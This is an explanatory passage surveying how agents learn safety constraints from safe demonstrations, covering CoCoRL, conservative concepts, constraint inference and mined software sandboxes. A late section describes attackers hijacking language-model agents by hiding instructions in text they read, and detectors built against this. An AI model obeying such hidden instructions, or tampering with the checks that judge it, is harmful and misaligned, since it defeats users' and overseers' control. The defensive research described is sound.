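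No larger set has this guarantee. The flat sides of the hull are limits on weighted sums of features, so they could be the true constraints. If they were, all the demonstrations would still be safe and every policy outside the hull would be forbidden. The hull is the least hypothesis, in the sense used earlier for classes closed under intersection. The agent can also give the flat sides to a standard learning algorithm as constraints and then pursue a new reward.

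### A robot and a loading zone

A warehouse robot's behavior might be described by a single feature, the number of times it enters a loading zone. If one demonstrator averages 0.2 entries per run and another 0.6, the hull is the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. The robot may average 0.4, either by copying each demonstrator half the time or by following a new route.

The robot must refuse a policy that averages 0.7 entries into the zone, because the true limit could be 0.6. It must also refuse one that averages 0.1, because it doesn't know that the zone is dangerous. The real constraint might be a minimum of 0.2 entries, for example because somebody has to check a fire door there. If the designers tell the robot that fewer entries are never worse, the narrowest range that fits becomes 0 to 0.6. The robot then accepts 0.1 and still refuses 0.7.

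A limit on an average does not forbid rare disasters. A policy that avoids the zone in 99 runs out of 100 and enters it 40 times in the other also averages 0.4 entries per run, so the robot accepts it. If 40 entries in one run would injure someone, the true constraint isn't a limit on the average number of entries, and the hypothesis class doesn't contain it. The designers could add a feature that marks any run with more than five entries, but only if they foresaw the problem. The hull would then exclude policies that have such runs, provided no demonstrator ever had one.

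The robot also has to estimate the averages from a finite number of runs. If the second demonstrator really averages 0.6 but averages 0.8 in the recorded runs, the robot will accept too much. Lindner and colleagues show that with enough runs the excess is probably small. A stricter robot could accept only what is in the hull for every plausible value of the averages. If each estimate might be off by 0.05, it accepts 0.25 to 0.55. If each might be off by 0.25, it accepts nothing, because the two demonstrators might have the same average.

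### How the hull grows

CoCoRL's safety guarantee requires only that the demonstrators were safe, but the hull might be too small to be useful. To prove that it eventually becomes large enough, Lindner and colleagues also assume that the rewards are weighted sums of the features, that the agent's future rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards, and that each demonstrator does as well as the constraints allow.

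With such rewards, some best policy always lies at a corner of the permitted set. Suppose the robot may average anything from 0 to 0.7 entries. A demonstrator who benefits from entering the zone will average 0.7, and one who loses by it will average 0, so one of each reveals the whole range. If no demonstrator benefits from entering, the demonstrations never reveal the upper limit, but the robot's own tasks won't require it to enter either. This holds only if the demonstrators' rewards and the robot's come from the same distribution.

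If the permitted set has *N* corners, the probability that the agent misses the best permitted policy is at most δ after

*k* ≥ ln(δ/*N*) / ln(1 − δ/*N*)

demonstrations. For ten corners and δ = 0.1, that is 459 demonstrations. The number of corners can grow quickly as the number of features increases.

Lindner and colleagues give a similar bound for demonstrators who only tend to prefer better policies, but their proof treats a probability density as a probability. When policies vary continuously, such a demonstrator has zero probability of choosing a corner exactly, so the bound can't hold as stated. The more important conclusion, that the agent's expected loss shrinks toward zero, should still hold, because demonstrations will keep landing closer to the corners.

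### Tests on grids and at an intersection

The first tests used grids of 100 cells, with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that had a limit on how often the agent could visit them. CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best possible score as the number of demonstrations grew. Lindner and colleagues compared it with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and none of the three learned safe policies.

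Suppose an agent has two actions and may take each one at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose between them with a fair coin. For this policy to be optimal, the reward must be equal for both actions. But then always taking the first action is just as good, even though it breaks the limit on that action.

Another rival method copied every demonstration perfectly and used whichever copy scored best on the new task. On the original grids, and on the same grids with new goals, it did exactly as well as CoCoRL, as expected, because the best policy in the hull for these rewards is at a corner, and every corner is a demonstration. For the final test, the researchers removed the random slips that had sometimes moved the agent during the demonstrations. The copied policies then broke the constraints, while CoCoRL kept the learned limits and found new policies that satisfied them.

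The second set of tests used a simulated four-way intersection. In one, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the agent had to drive straight ahead. In another, the other drivers were cautious during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL stayed within the true limits throughout, and it scored well once it had about 200 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with its reward, such as the speed limit.

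When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then stood still before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. The agent hadn't learned from the demonstrations that standing still was permitted. The researchers supplied that knowledge, much as the warehouse designers might tell their robot that fewer entries are never worse.

"Safe" has a weak meaning in these tests. The true constraints allowed collisions in up to 5 percent of steps and speeding in up to 20 percent.

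The choice of features also contributed a good deal to the result. The simulator had nine, but Lindner and colleagues used only the four that the true constraints depended on: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. They explain that the method works with all nine but needs more demonstrations, and more diverse ones. Diversity would have been essential for the test of driving straight ahead, because one of the omitted features records whether the car reached its goal by going straight. Without such diversity, that feature would have been zero in every demonstration and therefore everywhere in the hull, so the agent could never have completed the task.

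### Judging single steps

A limit on averages can't rule out a particular dangerous step. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents an algorithm that learns which individual steps are permitted. The algorithm draws a box around all the recorded steps, with one dimension for each feature. It then looks for a feature whose values form separate clusters, splits the box between the clusters and repeats the process inside each part. An agent in training is penalized for every step outside the resulting smaller boxes.

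In their illustration, the demonstrators travel from the bottom left of a square to the top right and avoid a forbidden area on the way. The algorithm finds two boxes, one along the bottom and one up the right side:

- *x* from 0.1 to 0.7 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.3
- *x* from 0.7 to 0.9 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.9

A union of boxes need not be convex, although Baert and colleagues argue that it is and appeal to the work of Lindner and colleagues for safety. The points (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) each lie in one of these boxes, but the point halfway between them, (0.6, 0.5), lies in neither. The guarantee of CoCoRL, Lindner and colleagues' method, therefore doesn't carry over. A convex set would be worse for this task anyway, because a convex hull of the recorded positions would cut across the area the demonstrators had gone around.

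The evidence for the method comes from experiments. In simulations, robots had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. The trained agents came close to their demonstrators in both reward and cost, but the demonstrators themselves did not avoid the hazards completely. Baert and colleagues also took constraints learned from one task and used them in the other. These are the averages for the simpler of two robots, where the cost measures violations of the true constraints:

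| Constraints learned from | Task performed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a goal | reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| pushing a box | reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| pushing a box | pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| reaching a goal | pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The constraints learned from the pushing task were tighter. When applied to the goal-reaching task, they prevented most violations but also nearly all success. The constraints learned from goal-reaching were too loose for pushing and doubled the violations there. The same hazards were forbidden in both tasks, so the learned constraints must partly describe how the demonstrators did their particular task.

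Recordings of real drivers on German highways gave similarly mixed results. Agents trained with the learned rules had fewer collisions and left the road less often than agents trained without them, including agents with a reward that engineers had designed to prevent such accidents. But one rule set a minimum speed, which would be wrong in a traffic jam. Another pushed the car into a lane further left for no obvious reason, and Baert and colleagues doubt that this rule is desirable.

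They also simplify the rules after training by deleting those that the agent rarely broke, reasoning that an agent seeking reward will keep running into the constraints that matter. This widens the permitted set based on what the agent pursued during training rather than on new safe demonstrations. If a later task puts a reward in an area that previously had none, the rule that kept the agent out may already have been deleted.

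### Conservative concepts

AI safety researchers have also proposed that an agent should interpret its *goals* narrowly. Taylor and colleagues (2016) give the example of a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then make one. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce. The narrowest rule covers only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, and since the system can't copy any of those exactly, nothing it made would qualify. Taylor and colleagues want the system to learn a *conservative concept* that falls between these two rules. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear definition of one or knows whether a natural definition exists.

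Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *conservative concept* asks for a rule that is fairly simple and accepts as little as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of some concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" is simple but also covers −1 and astronomically large numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and much narrower. If the hypothesis class includes a rule that accepts only the four examples, the subset principle alone would require the learner to choose it. Yudkowsky avoids this by also favoring simplicity, as minimum description length does.

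Yudkowsky's example of an AI that has to make a safe burrito shows the advantage over ordinary classification most clearly. A system that learns the simplest rule has no reason to exclude poison unless it has seen a poisoned burrito marked as bad. Even then, it may learn to avoid botulinum toxin but still use ricin. If the system instead learns a narrow concept, its designers can show it ordinary burritos that happen not to be poisonous, and they don't have to list every poison.

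Taylor and colleagues suggest making this precise by accepting only what is unambiguously positive. The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and accepts an item if all of them classify it as positive. If every hypothesis that fits the examples counts as plausible, this rule gives the closure again. When the hypotheses conflict, the learner can ask a person. In a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), the number of questions has a guaranteed limit. But efficient methods exist only for simple hypothesis classes, and the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

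The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts needed separate study. He considered the case hopeless if the designers can't check whether something is a good burrito and simply hope that the system will generalize as intended. If they can check reliably, they can reward the system for passing the check. A system that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then have a strong incentive to use it, without special work on conservatism. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumed a check that the system couldn't tamper with and that would catch poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano thought a good enough judge was possible but would require solving several large research problems.

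A narrow concept may also fail if the agent searches it hard enough. CoCoRL's agent ends up at a corner of the hull whenever its reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it tends to act where an error in the boundary would matter. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the agent report unusual steps in its plans to a person before taking them. It also suggests counting an option as unusual if it is the only normal-looking one with the special property the agent is searching for. Yudkowsky warns that this could backfire, since any plan the agent chooses has the special property of being the one it chose.

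### Features that nobody included

All these methods make the agent cautious only about features it can represent. Suppose the warehouse robot counts its entries into the loading zone but doesn't record its speed, and the demonstrators always entered at walking pace. The robot accepts a policy that enters at full speed 0.4 times per run, because that policy falls inside the hull. More demonstrations won't help, because the robot won't record speed in those either. Hale and Reiss's card learner, who knew only colors, accepted diamonds along with hearts for the same reason.

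As with the box drawn around the permitted speeds and loads, the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true rule. An agent pursuing a reward may make the error as large as possible. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimizer will often push variables to extreme values if its objective doesn't include them. If the robot saves time by going faster, it will enter the zone as fast as it can.

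Yudkowsky's burritos raise the same problem. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph, so a narrow concept of burrito *images* doesn't exclude poisoned burritos. The concept has to apply to the burritos themselves, and the system's model of them must include whatever makes some poisonous. Even features that define a goal well may later stop making sense, as the ether did in physics. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering" in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

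Adding more features to fix this also gives the agent more reasons to refuse. If the warehouse robot records the temperature and all the demonstrations took place at 20 degrees, it will refuse to work at 21. The designers can delete temperature from the list if they know it doesn't matter, as Lindner and colleagues did with five of their nine features. But an agent that has only safe demonstrations can't tell which of the features that stayed constant matter.

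Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* suggests a way to limit harm without a list of relevant features. Suppose the system knows how often people produce each possible burrito, described atom by atom, and never makes any burrito more than eight times as often as they do. Its expected harm is then at most eight times that of ordinary burritos, whatever property causes the harm. But nearly every new way of making burritos produces some that were previously very unlikely, so the system may be unable to make burritos at all. The bound is also much weaker for harm that depends on many burritos together. For a message hidden across a hundred of them, the factor could be as large as 8¹⁰⁰.

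Armstrong found a stranger problem in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017). Suppose a burst of cosmic rays has left all the example burritos unusually high in radioactive carbon. When the system has to make its own, the ingredients are back to normal, so an ordinary burrito no longer matches the examples. If the system has also learned to tolerate metal because some examples contained bits of foil, the closest match may be a burrito full of tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon atoms until the proportions are right. Armstrong calls the example contrived, but it does show that a system that tries to stay close to its examples may do something bizarre to reproduce a property they share by accident.

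### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods for robots mostly learn more from safe data by making extra assumptions. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates alternatives that would have met the demonstrator's objective better and treats them as unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also generates artificial negative examples. Both depend on assumptions about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) gives up strict caution instead. Its agent knows the task's reward and weighs it against an estimate of how safe each situation is, so it may take a potentially unsafe step if the likely reward is high enough.

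In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) train a filter for language models on acceptable prompts only, and it flags any prompt that differs too much from them. The filter achieved state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks, including tests for toxic language, attempts to get around a model's safeguards and excessive refusals. It raised up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialized safety models, and a version trained on safe English text worked in more than 14 languages.

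The filter raises few false alarms, even though it was trained only on positive examples, because it estimates how typical a prompt is and allows some deviation instead of using the narrowest set that fits its data. This avoids much of the undergeneralization but gives up the guarantee that everything the filter accepts is permitted. A harmful request in ordinary language could still look typical. The filter also classifies what users ask for, which is a different problem from deciding which actions an agent may take.

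Detectors for language-model agents come closer to that problem. These agents act by calling tools, such as programs that read files or send email, and an attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in the text it reads. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that learns the normal order of tool calls and how they relate, then flags sequences that don't fit. Its test data include thousands of normal sequences from two kinds of agents. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis scores above 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, but it needs labeled templates for each scenario.

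High scores on known scenarios are weak evidence of how a detector will respond when an agent gets a new tool. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares tests of such detectors and finds that only Praetor's developers tested their detector against attackers who adapt to it. It also describes a neural network with a special input for "unknown tool". No training example contains an unknown tool, so the network never learns how to respond to that input. A detector that strictly followed the subset principle would reject every sequence with an unfamiliar tool, which is safe but makes the tool useless until somebody demonstrates it. The network has no such default, and its response to a new tool depends partly on the random weights it had before training.

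CoCoRL's guarantee therefore covers only constraints on feature averages, and only if someone has chosen the right features. The results for language-model agents are detection rates on particular tests, and they do not show that everything a detector accepts is permitted.

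## Agents that also assume the demonstrator had a goal

An agent that knows only that its demonstrations were safe can't tell a forbidden action from one that nobody tried. It can learn more if it also knows what the demonstrators wanted. When somebody in a hurry walks around a lawn instead of across it, walking on the lawn is probably not allowed. The absence of the shorter route is a form of indirect negative evidence, because one would expect to see people take it if it were allowed.

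### A detour on a small grid

Suppose a demonstrator moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and wants to make as few moves as possible. It goes from the left end of the middle row to the right end through the top row, which takes four moves.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | visited | visited | visited |
| Middle | start | forbidden | goal |
| Bottom | undecided | undecided | undecided |

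The only shorter route goes straight through the center in two moves. If the demonstrator took the shortest permitted route, the center must be forbidden. The demonstrator's choice doesn't show whether the bottom row is permitted, because going that way would also have taken four moves.

The evidence is often less precise. If two cells, *a* and *b*, lie between the start and the goal, a detour shows only that at least one of them is forbidden. If somebody in a second demonstration crosses *a* on the way from the cell above it to the cell below it, then *a* is permitted and *b* must be forbidden.

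### Learning from routes nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this reasoning into a general method. The learner knows how the robot can move and what each demonstrator was trying to minimize, such as distance.

1. For each demonstration, the learner samples cheaper routes that the robot could have followed to the same goal.
2. It labels each of these routes unsafe, meaning that at least one cell on it is forbidden.
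3. It looks for a map of forbidden cells that fits both kinds of route. If *u*ᵢ is 1 when cell *i* is forbidden and 0 when it is permitted, the *u*ᵢ must add up to 0 along every demonstration and to at least 1 along every cheaper route.
4. To find out which cells are certainly forbidden, it marks each unvisited cell as permitted in turn and checks whether any map still fits.

The learner can rule out more maps when a more efficient route differs only slightly from the demonstration. If an unsafe route includes five unvisited cells, knowing only that the route is unsafe rules out one in 32 of the possible maps, those in which all five cells are safe. If it includes only one unvisited cell, this rules out half the maps.

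Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area:

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the demonstrations | Maps that also fit the unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells were still unvisited. All three remaining maps mark six of these as forbidden, and each also marks at least one of the other two. The learner can't tell which, because no better route crosses only one of them.

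Yet a learner that strictly follows the subset principle gains nothing from this. A map that forbids every unvisited cell is also consistent with the unsafe routes, so the narrowest permitted set still contains only the visited cells. The unsafe routes rule out the widest permitted sets, because they show where the learner must not go.

### Assuming a shape

This changes if the learner knows something about the shape of the forbidden area. Suppose the forbidden area in the small grid is a single rectangle. It contains the center, and any rectangle containing both the center and the bottom left corner also contains the start, which is permitted. So the bottom left corner must be permitted, and so must the bottom right. The cell between them remains undecided. The narrowest permitted set has grown from five cells to seven because the learner knows that one cell is forbidden.

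Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) developed this version in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Their learner classifies a state as safe if every constraint that fits the data permits it, unsafe if every such constraint forbids it, and "unsure" otherwise. The safe states are again the closure, except that a hypothesis must now fit the inferred unsafe routes as well as the demonstrations.

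They tested the method on three simulated robots:

- An arm had to carry a cup without tilting it too far or getting too close to a person. From seven computer-generated demonstrations, the learner recovered the limits on all six position and angle variables. With five human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, it came close.
- For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on how fast it could rotate.
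- For an arm pushing a block, the learner had two demonstrations, and every state it classified as safe or unsafe really was.

These numbers are small partly because the researchers chose informative demonstrations and told the learner that the constraint was a box. When they didn't specify the shape, the learner used the smallest number of boxes that fit the data. A U-shaped obstacle took three boxes to describe, but after two demonstrations the learner was still using two and wrongly classified some permitted space as unsafe. Allowing more boxes than necessary preserves the guarantee but leaves more states undecided.

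### Starting with everything permitted

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the opposite end. Their learner begins with no constraints beyond those it already knows about, and adds one at a time to make the demonstrations less surprising. It assumes that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose routes with a high reward. If *R*(ξ) is the reward for route ξ, then

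*P*(ξ) = *e*^*R*(ξ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *e*^*R* over all permitted routes. Forbidding a route that nobody took reduces *Z* and so makes the demonstrations more probable.

Suppose each move in the small grid reduces the reward by one and the demonstrator considers only three routes: straight through the center, along the top or along the bottom.

| Forbidden | Probability of the top route |
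|---|---|
| nothing | 0.11 |
| the center | 0.50 |
| the center and the bottom | 1.00 |

The learner forbids the center first because this raises the likelihood of the demonstrations most. But forbidding the bottom row raises it too, so likelihood alone doesn't favor a wide permitted set. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may combine constraints freely, the answer with the highest likelihood is always to forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, which is also the answer under the subset principle.

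A stopping rule keeps the permitted set wide. The learner adds a constraint only if it brings the predicted routes closer to the observed ones by more than a chosen threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure this with KL divergence. Forbidding the center improves the fit by 1.55, and forbidding the bottom row improves it by another 0.69. With a threshold of 1, the learner would stop after the center, but with 0.1, the value they used in their main examples, it would also forbid the bottom row. The measure depends on how often each route occurs relative to the others, so one trip along the top has the same effect as a hundred. Forbidding the bottom row would be reasonable after a hundred trips, because someone with no preference between two equally good routes would be unlikely to pick the same one every time.

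In tests on an 81-cell grid, the learner inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The learner detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three free cells.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends this method to systems whose actions have uncertain outcomes, where the learner must also estimate how much risk the demonstrator accepts. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on the method.

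### Why one task is not enough

A demonstrator with a single task has no reason to visit most permitted places. In the small grid, someone who only travels from left to right may never enter the bottom row. But if they also have to fetch something from the bottom right corner and walk there along the bottom row, the learner finds out that all three undecided cells are permitted.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains how a learner with one task can go wrong. The method alternates between finding the constraint that best separates the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's and finding the most rewarding behavior under that constraint. Agents in training usually act a little randomly, so they visit every place they can reach at least occasionally. The constraint that best separates them from the demonstrator therefore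 forbids every place the demonstrator didn't visit.

One remedy is to learn a single constraint from several tasks with different rewards. In a test with ten tasks, a simulated four-legged robot moved through a maze whose walls it could pass through but wasn't supposed to. A learner that saw demonstrations of only one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten didn't work either. A learner trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze.

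The transfer experiments by Baert and colleagues also suggest that one task is too narrow a basis for learning constraints. Constraints learned from box-pushing had kept their simpler robot from reaching goals. When it used constraints learned from a different robot that had been reaching goals, it earned a reward of 12.2 but violated the true constraints more often.

Identifying a constraint completely takes far more variety. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the learner needs as many independent demonstrators' policies as there are combinations of states and actions. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions each, that is 100 policies, and the constraint must restrict each one. With fewer tasks, the learner can still be about as safe as the demonstrators on average, as long as its future tasks come from the same distribution, but this doesn't guarantee safety on any particular task.

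### Careless demonstrators

All these methods can go wrong when the demonstrator takes a detour for no good reason. The detour can make the agent too cautious or even unsafe. Suppose the demonstrator in the small grid went along the top to enjoy the view, and the only forbidden cell is the bottom left corner. A learner that assumes a single forbidden rectangle will conclude that the center is forbidden, and therefore that the bottom left corner is permitted. A learner that inferred only that the demonstrated path was safe would have stayed out of that corner.

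Chou and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing for some inefficiency. If a demonstration costs *c*, and demonstrators never spend more than 1 + δ times the lowest permitted cost, then any route that costs less than

*c* / (1 + δ)

must break a constraint. In the grid, if demonstrators' routes are at most 50 percent longer than necessary, the best permitted route takes at least 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7 moves, so the center is still forbidden. If the routes can be twice as long as necessary, nothing follows. The difficulty is knowing how careless people are. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes at least 10 percent cheaper than the demonstration as certainly unsafe and slightly cheaper ones as probably unsafe. The learned map had the largest error of all their tests.

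Kim and colleagues simulated carelessness by adding random noise to the demonstrators' actions. The learner no longer recovered the true constraint, but the agent it trained performed better than the demonstrators and was just as safe.

A demonstrator can also carelessly break a constraint. Scobee and Sastry's learner never adds a constraint that even one demonstration violates, so a single lapse can make it permit too much. Kim and colleagues promise only that the agent will be about as safe as its demonstrators, so the demonstrators' lapses carry over to the agent too.

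### Unknown goals and useless actions

A learner can't infer a constraint from a detour if the demonstrator might have wanted a long route. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) studies learners that know the goal only roughly. It also doesn't require demonstrators to find the best route overall, and assumes only that no small change would have improved the route they took.

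In one test, two unknown weights determined how much the demonstrator cared about horizontal and vertical movement. The weights could be negative, so the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible, and the learner could not classify any area as safe or unsafe. In another, the cost function had twenty unknown weights, but all were positive, so longer movements always cost more. The learner recovered the constraint exactly. Success depends on whether any goal the learner considers possible would explain the detour without a constraint, not on how many details of the goal are unknown.

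The method also worked on harder problems. In one, a simulated robot bartender had to serve drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or making sweeping movements near the customer. The learner recovered all 15 unknown limits from five human demonstrations. It also learned constraints with 23 unknown limits from six quadrotor demonstrations, and did better overall than the 2019 method, even though only the older method was given the exact cost function.

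Knowing the demonstrator's goal doesn't help an agent learn that an action is forbidden if the action wouldn't have served that goal anyway. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, the goal was to the right along the bottom edge, and one of the true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The learner didn't find this constraint because demonstrators wouldn't have moved that way even if it were allowed. If a later task makes the move useful, an agent that permits whatever it has no reason to forbid will make it.

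| Learner | After a pointless detour | After a demonstrator breaks a rule | If the forbidden action was never useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only the safety of the demonstrations (as CoCoRL does) | stays safe | accepts the violation | refuses the action |
| Chou and colleagues | may forbid too much, or wrongly call something safe | accepts the violation | is unsure |
| Scobee and Sastry | may forbid too much | accepts the violation | permits the action |
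| Kim and colleagues | may forbid too much | allows similar violations | may permit the action |

These papers appeared between 2018 and 2023. Newer methods, such as *DEMONSTRATE* and the 2026 method by Zhang, Chou and Chiu, also assume that the demonstrator had a goal.

### Acting when the data leave a question open

An agent must still choose whether to enter states that the demonstrations leave undecided. A cautious agent enters a state only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations permits it, and a permissive agent avoids a state only if every such constraint forbids it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) compares both with an agent that estimates how likely each plan is to be safe and updates the estimate when its sensors detect an obstacle or a violation.

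They ran two tests with simulated quadrotors. In the first, the quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size, and they measured the average number of violations. In the second, it flew through a maze, and they measured the cost of the flight.

| How the agent treats undecided states | Violations with a load | Cost in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| avoids them all | no plan reaches the goal in time | 6.29 |
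| weighs their risk | 0.54 | 1.28 |
| enters them freely | 9.10 | 5.51 |

The cautious agent couldn't finish the first task because no route within the time limit satisfied every possible constraint. The permissive agent kept running into constraints, and in the maze it lost time exploring a probable dead end.

The agent that weighed the risk did best in both tests, but it had two advantages. The true constraints came from the same probability distribution it used to estimate the risks, so its estimates were accurate from the start. It could also survive a violation and learn from it. An average of 0.54 violations would be far too many in a setting where the first one is a disaster.

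## Software permissions derived from observed behavior

Most programs can reach far more of a computer than they need. A mail program usually runs with all the rights of its user, so it can open the user's tax records as easily as the inbox. An administrator could list everything the program needs and forbid the rest, but few people know a program's needs in that much detail. Several tools therefore record what a program does in ordinary use and then permit only that. The recorded actions are the positive examples, and the resulting policy is the hypothesis. If the program later tries something the recordings didn't cover, the system can refuse and ask a person.

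### From a log to a policy

AppArmor is a security system for Linux that limits which files and other resources each program may use. The rules for one program are its *profile*. SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line* explains how an administrator can build a profile from observed behavior:

1. The administrator puts the program in learning mode and uses as many of its functions as possible, for days or weeks if necessary. AppArmor blocks nothing during this time, but it logs every access that the profile doesn't yet cover.
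2. A tool goes through the log and presents each access to the administrator, who allows it, denies it or replaces the exact file name with a broader pattern.
3. The administrator switches the profile to enforce mode, and AppArmor blocks everything else.
4. AppArmor logs what it blocks. The administrator can run the same tool on these entries and widen the profile where a refusal was a mistake.

A person takes part in steps 2 and 4, and each "deny" is a negative example, so this isn't learning from positive examples alone. According to the manual page for AppArmor's *aa-logprof* (2026), the tool offers the same choice for special powers, such as changing the system clock.

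The administrator can also use other people's knowledge. When a web server reads the file that lists user groups, it is usually looking up a name. SUSE recommends allowing the read with a ready-made set of rules that covers everything such lookups need, including files this server has never opened.

Cloud companies offer similar tools. *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes one from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that reads up to 90 days of activity logs for a user or program and drafts a policy listing the actions it finds. For many actions, the draft leaves a blank for the resources they apply to, such as a particular database. The administrator has to fill it in, and so decides how widely to permit those actions.

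### Three files in one folder

Suppose a reporting program has read *january.csv*, *february.csv* and *march.csv* in the *sales* folder. The folder also contains *salaries.csv*, which the program should never read.

| The policy permits | *april.csv*, next month | *salaries.csv* | a password file elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three files | wrongly refused | refused | refused |
| the folder | permitted | wrongly permitted | refused |
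| the whole disk | permitted | wrongly permitted | wrongly permitted |

Each policy contains the one above it, so the subset principle selects the one that permits only the three files, and the program stops working in April. If the administrator could only permit whole folders or the whole disk, the principle would select the folder. So deciding how broad the rules should be is the same as choosing a hypothesis class.

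A pattern that accepts only the names of months would get all three cases right, but the administrator would have to know that the program reads monthly reports. It might be easier to move *salaries.csv* to another folder, which would make the folder rule correct.

SUSE describes a similar choice for a file server. The log shows that the server read *y2k.jpg*. The administrator can permit that file, all JPEG images in the folder, everything in the folder, or everything in the folder and its subfolders. SUSE recommends the broader options, which is reasonable for a program whose job is to share files. This server can also access only its own part of the disk, so even the broadest option is limited to that part. For permission to write files, SUSE advises narrower patterns.

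### Interruptions in a test of 13 apps

In *Mining Sandboxes* (2016), Konrad Jamrozik, Philipp von Styp-Rekowsky and Andreas Zeller replaced the human who tries out the program with an automatic tester. A *sandbox* is a barrier that limits what a program can do. Their system, BoxMate, taps through an Android app, records which sensitive functions the app uses, and then builds a sandbox that permits only those. Jamrozik's thesis of the same name (2018) describes the tests in detail.

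BoxMate monitored 97 functions, such as those for reading the phone's location or contacts. Jamrozik compared two ways of generalizing from the recordings:

- The broader policy lets the app use any recorded function at any time.
- The narrower policy permits a function only after the same user action that triggered it during testing. The messaging app Snapchat, for example, could read phone numbers from the contacts only after the user tapped the button for finding friends.

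Both are narrower than Android's own permissions, under which an app that may read one contact may also delete them all.

The tester explored 13 popular apps, most for two hours. Under the broader policy, the number of newly discovered functions leveled off within an hour for 11 apps and within two hours for the others. Under the narrower policy, the number had still not leveled off for five apps after two hours. Jamrozik then scripted 18 everyday tasks, such as viewing a document or sending a picture, and counted how often the sandbox would have stopped to ask the user for permission.

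| | Broader policy | Narrower policy |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 2 | 8 |
| Tasks interrupted | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The two interruptions under the broader policy came from gaps in the recordings. The tester had no password for the eBay app, so it recorded none of the app's behavior after login. It also never found the stored photo that the scripted task opened in a photo editor. The narrower policy caused six more interruptions, including three from a memory-cleaning app.

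These are low numbers, but the tasks were the apps' main functions, which a tester is likely to find early. They are weak evidence about functions that people use once a year. *Scaling Up* (2025), a later study of mined sandboxes, describes the general expectation that testing more of an app's code produces a more accurate sandbox. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017) applies the same method to server software, using existing test suites to find which requests a program makes to the operating system.

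Jamrozik's test included no attacks, so it measured how much the sandbox inconvenienced users but not what it prevented. The closest it came to testing protection was a comparison of two versions of Snapchat. The newer version used seven functions that the older one hadn't. A user who ran it in the older version's sandbox would have had to approve new behavior in four situations, for example when the app read the phone's own number. The sandbox would likewise catch a malicious update that needed new functions, but not one that misused functions already on the list. Under the broader policy, an app that may read contacts and open internet connections can send the contacts to anyone.

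### Permissions for AI agents

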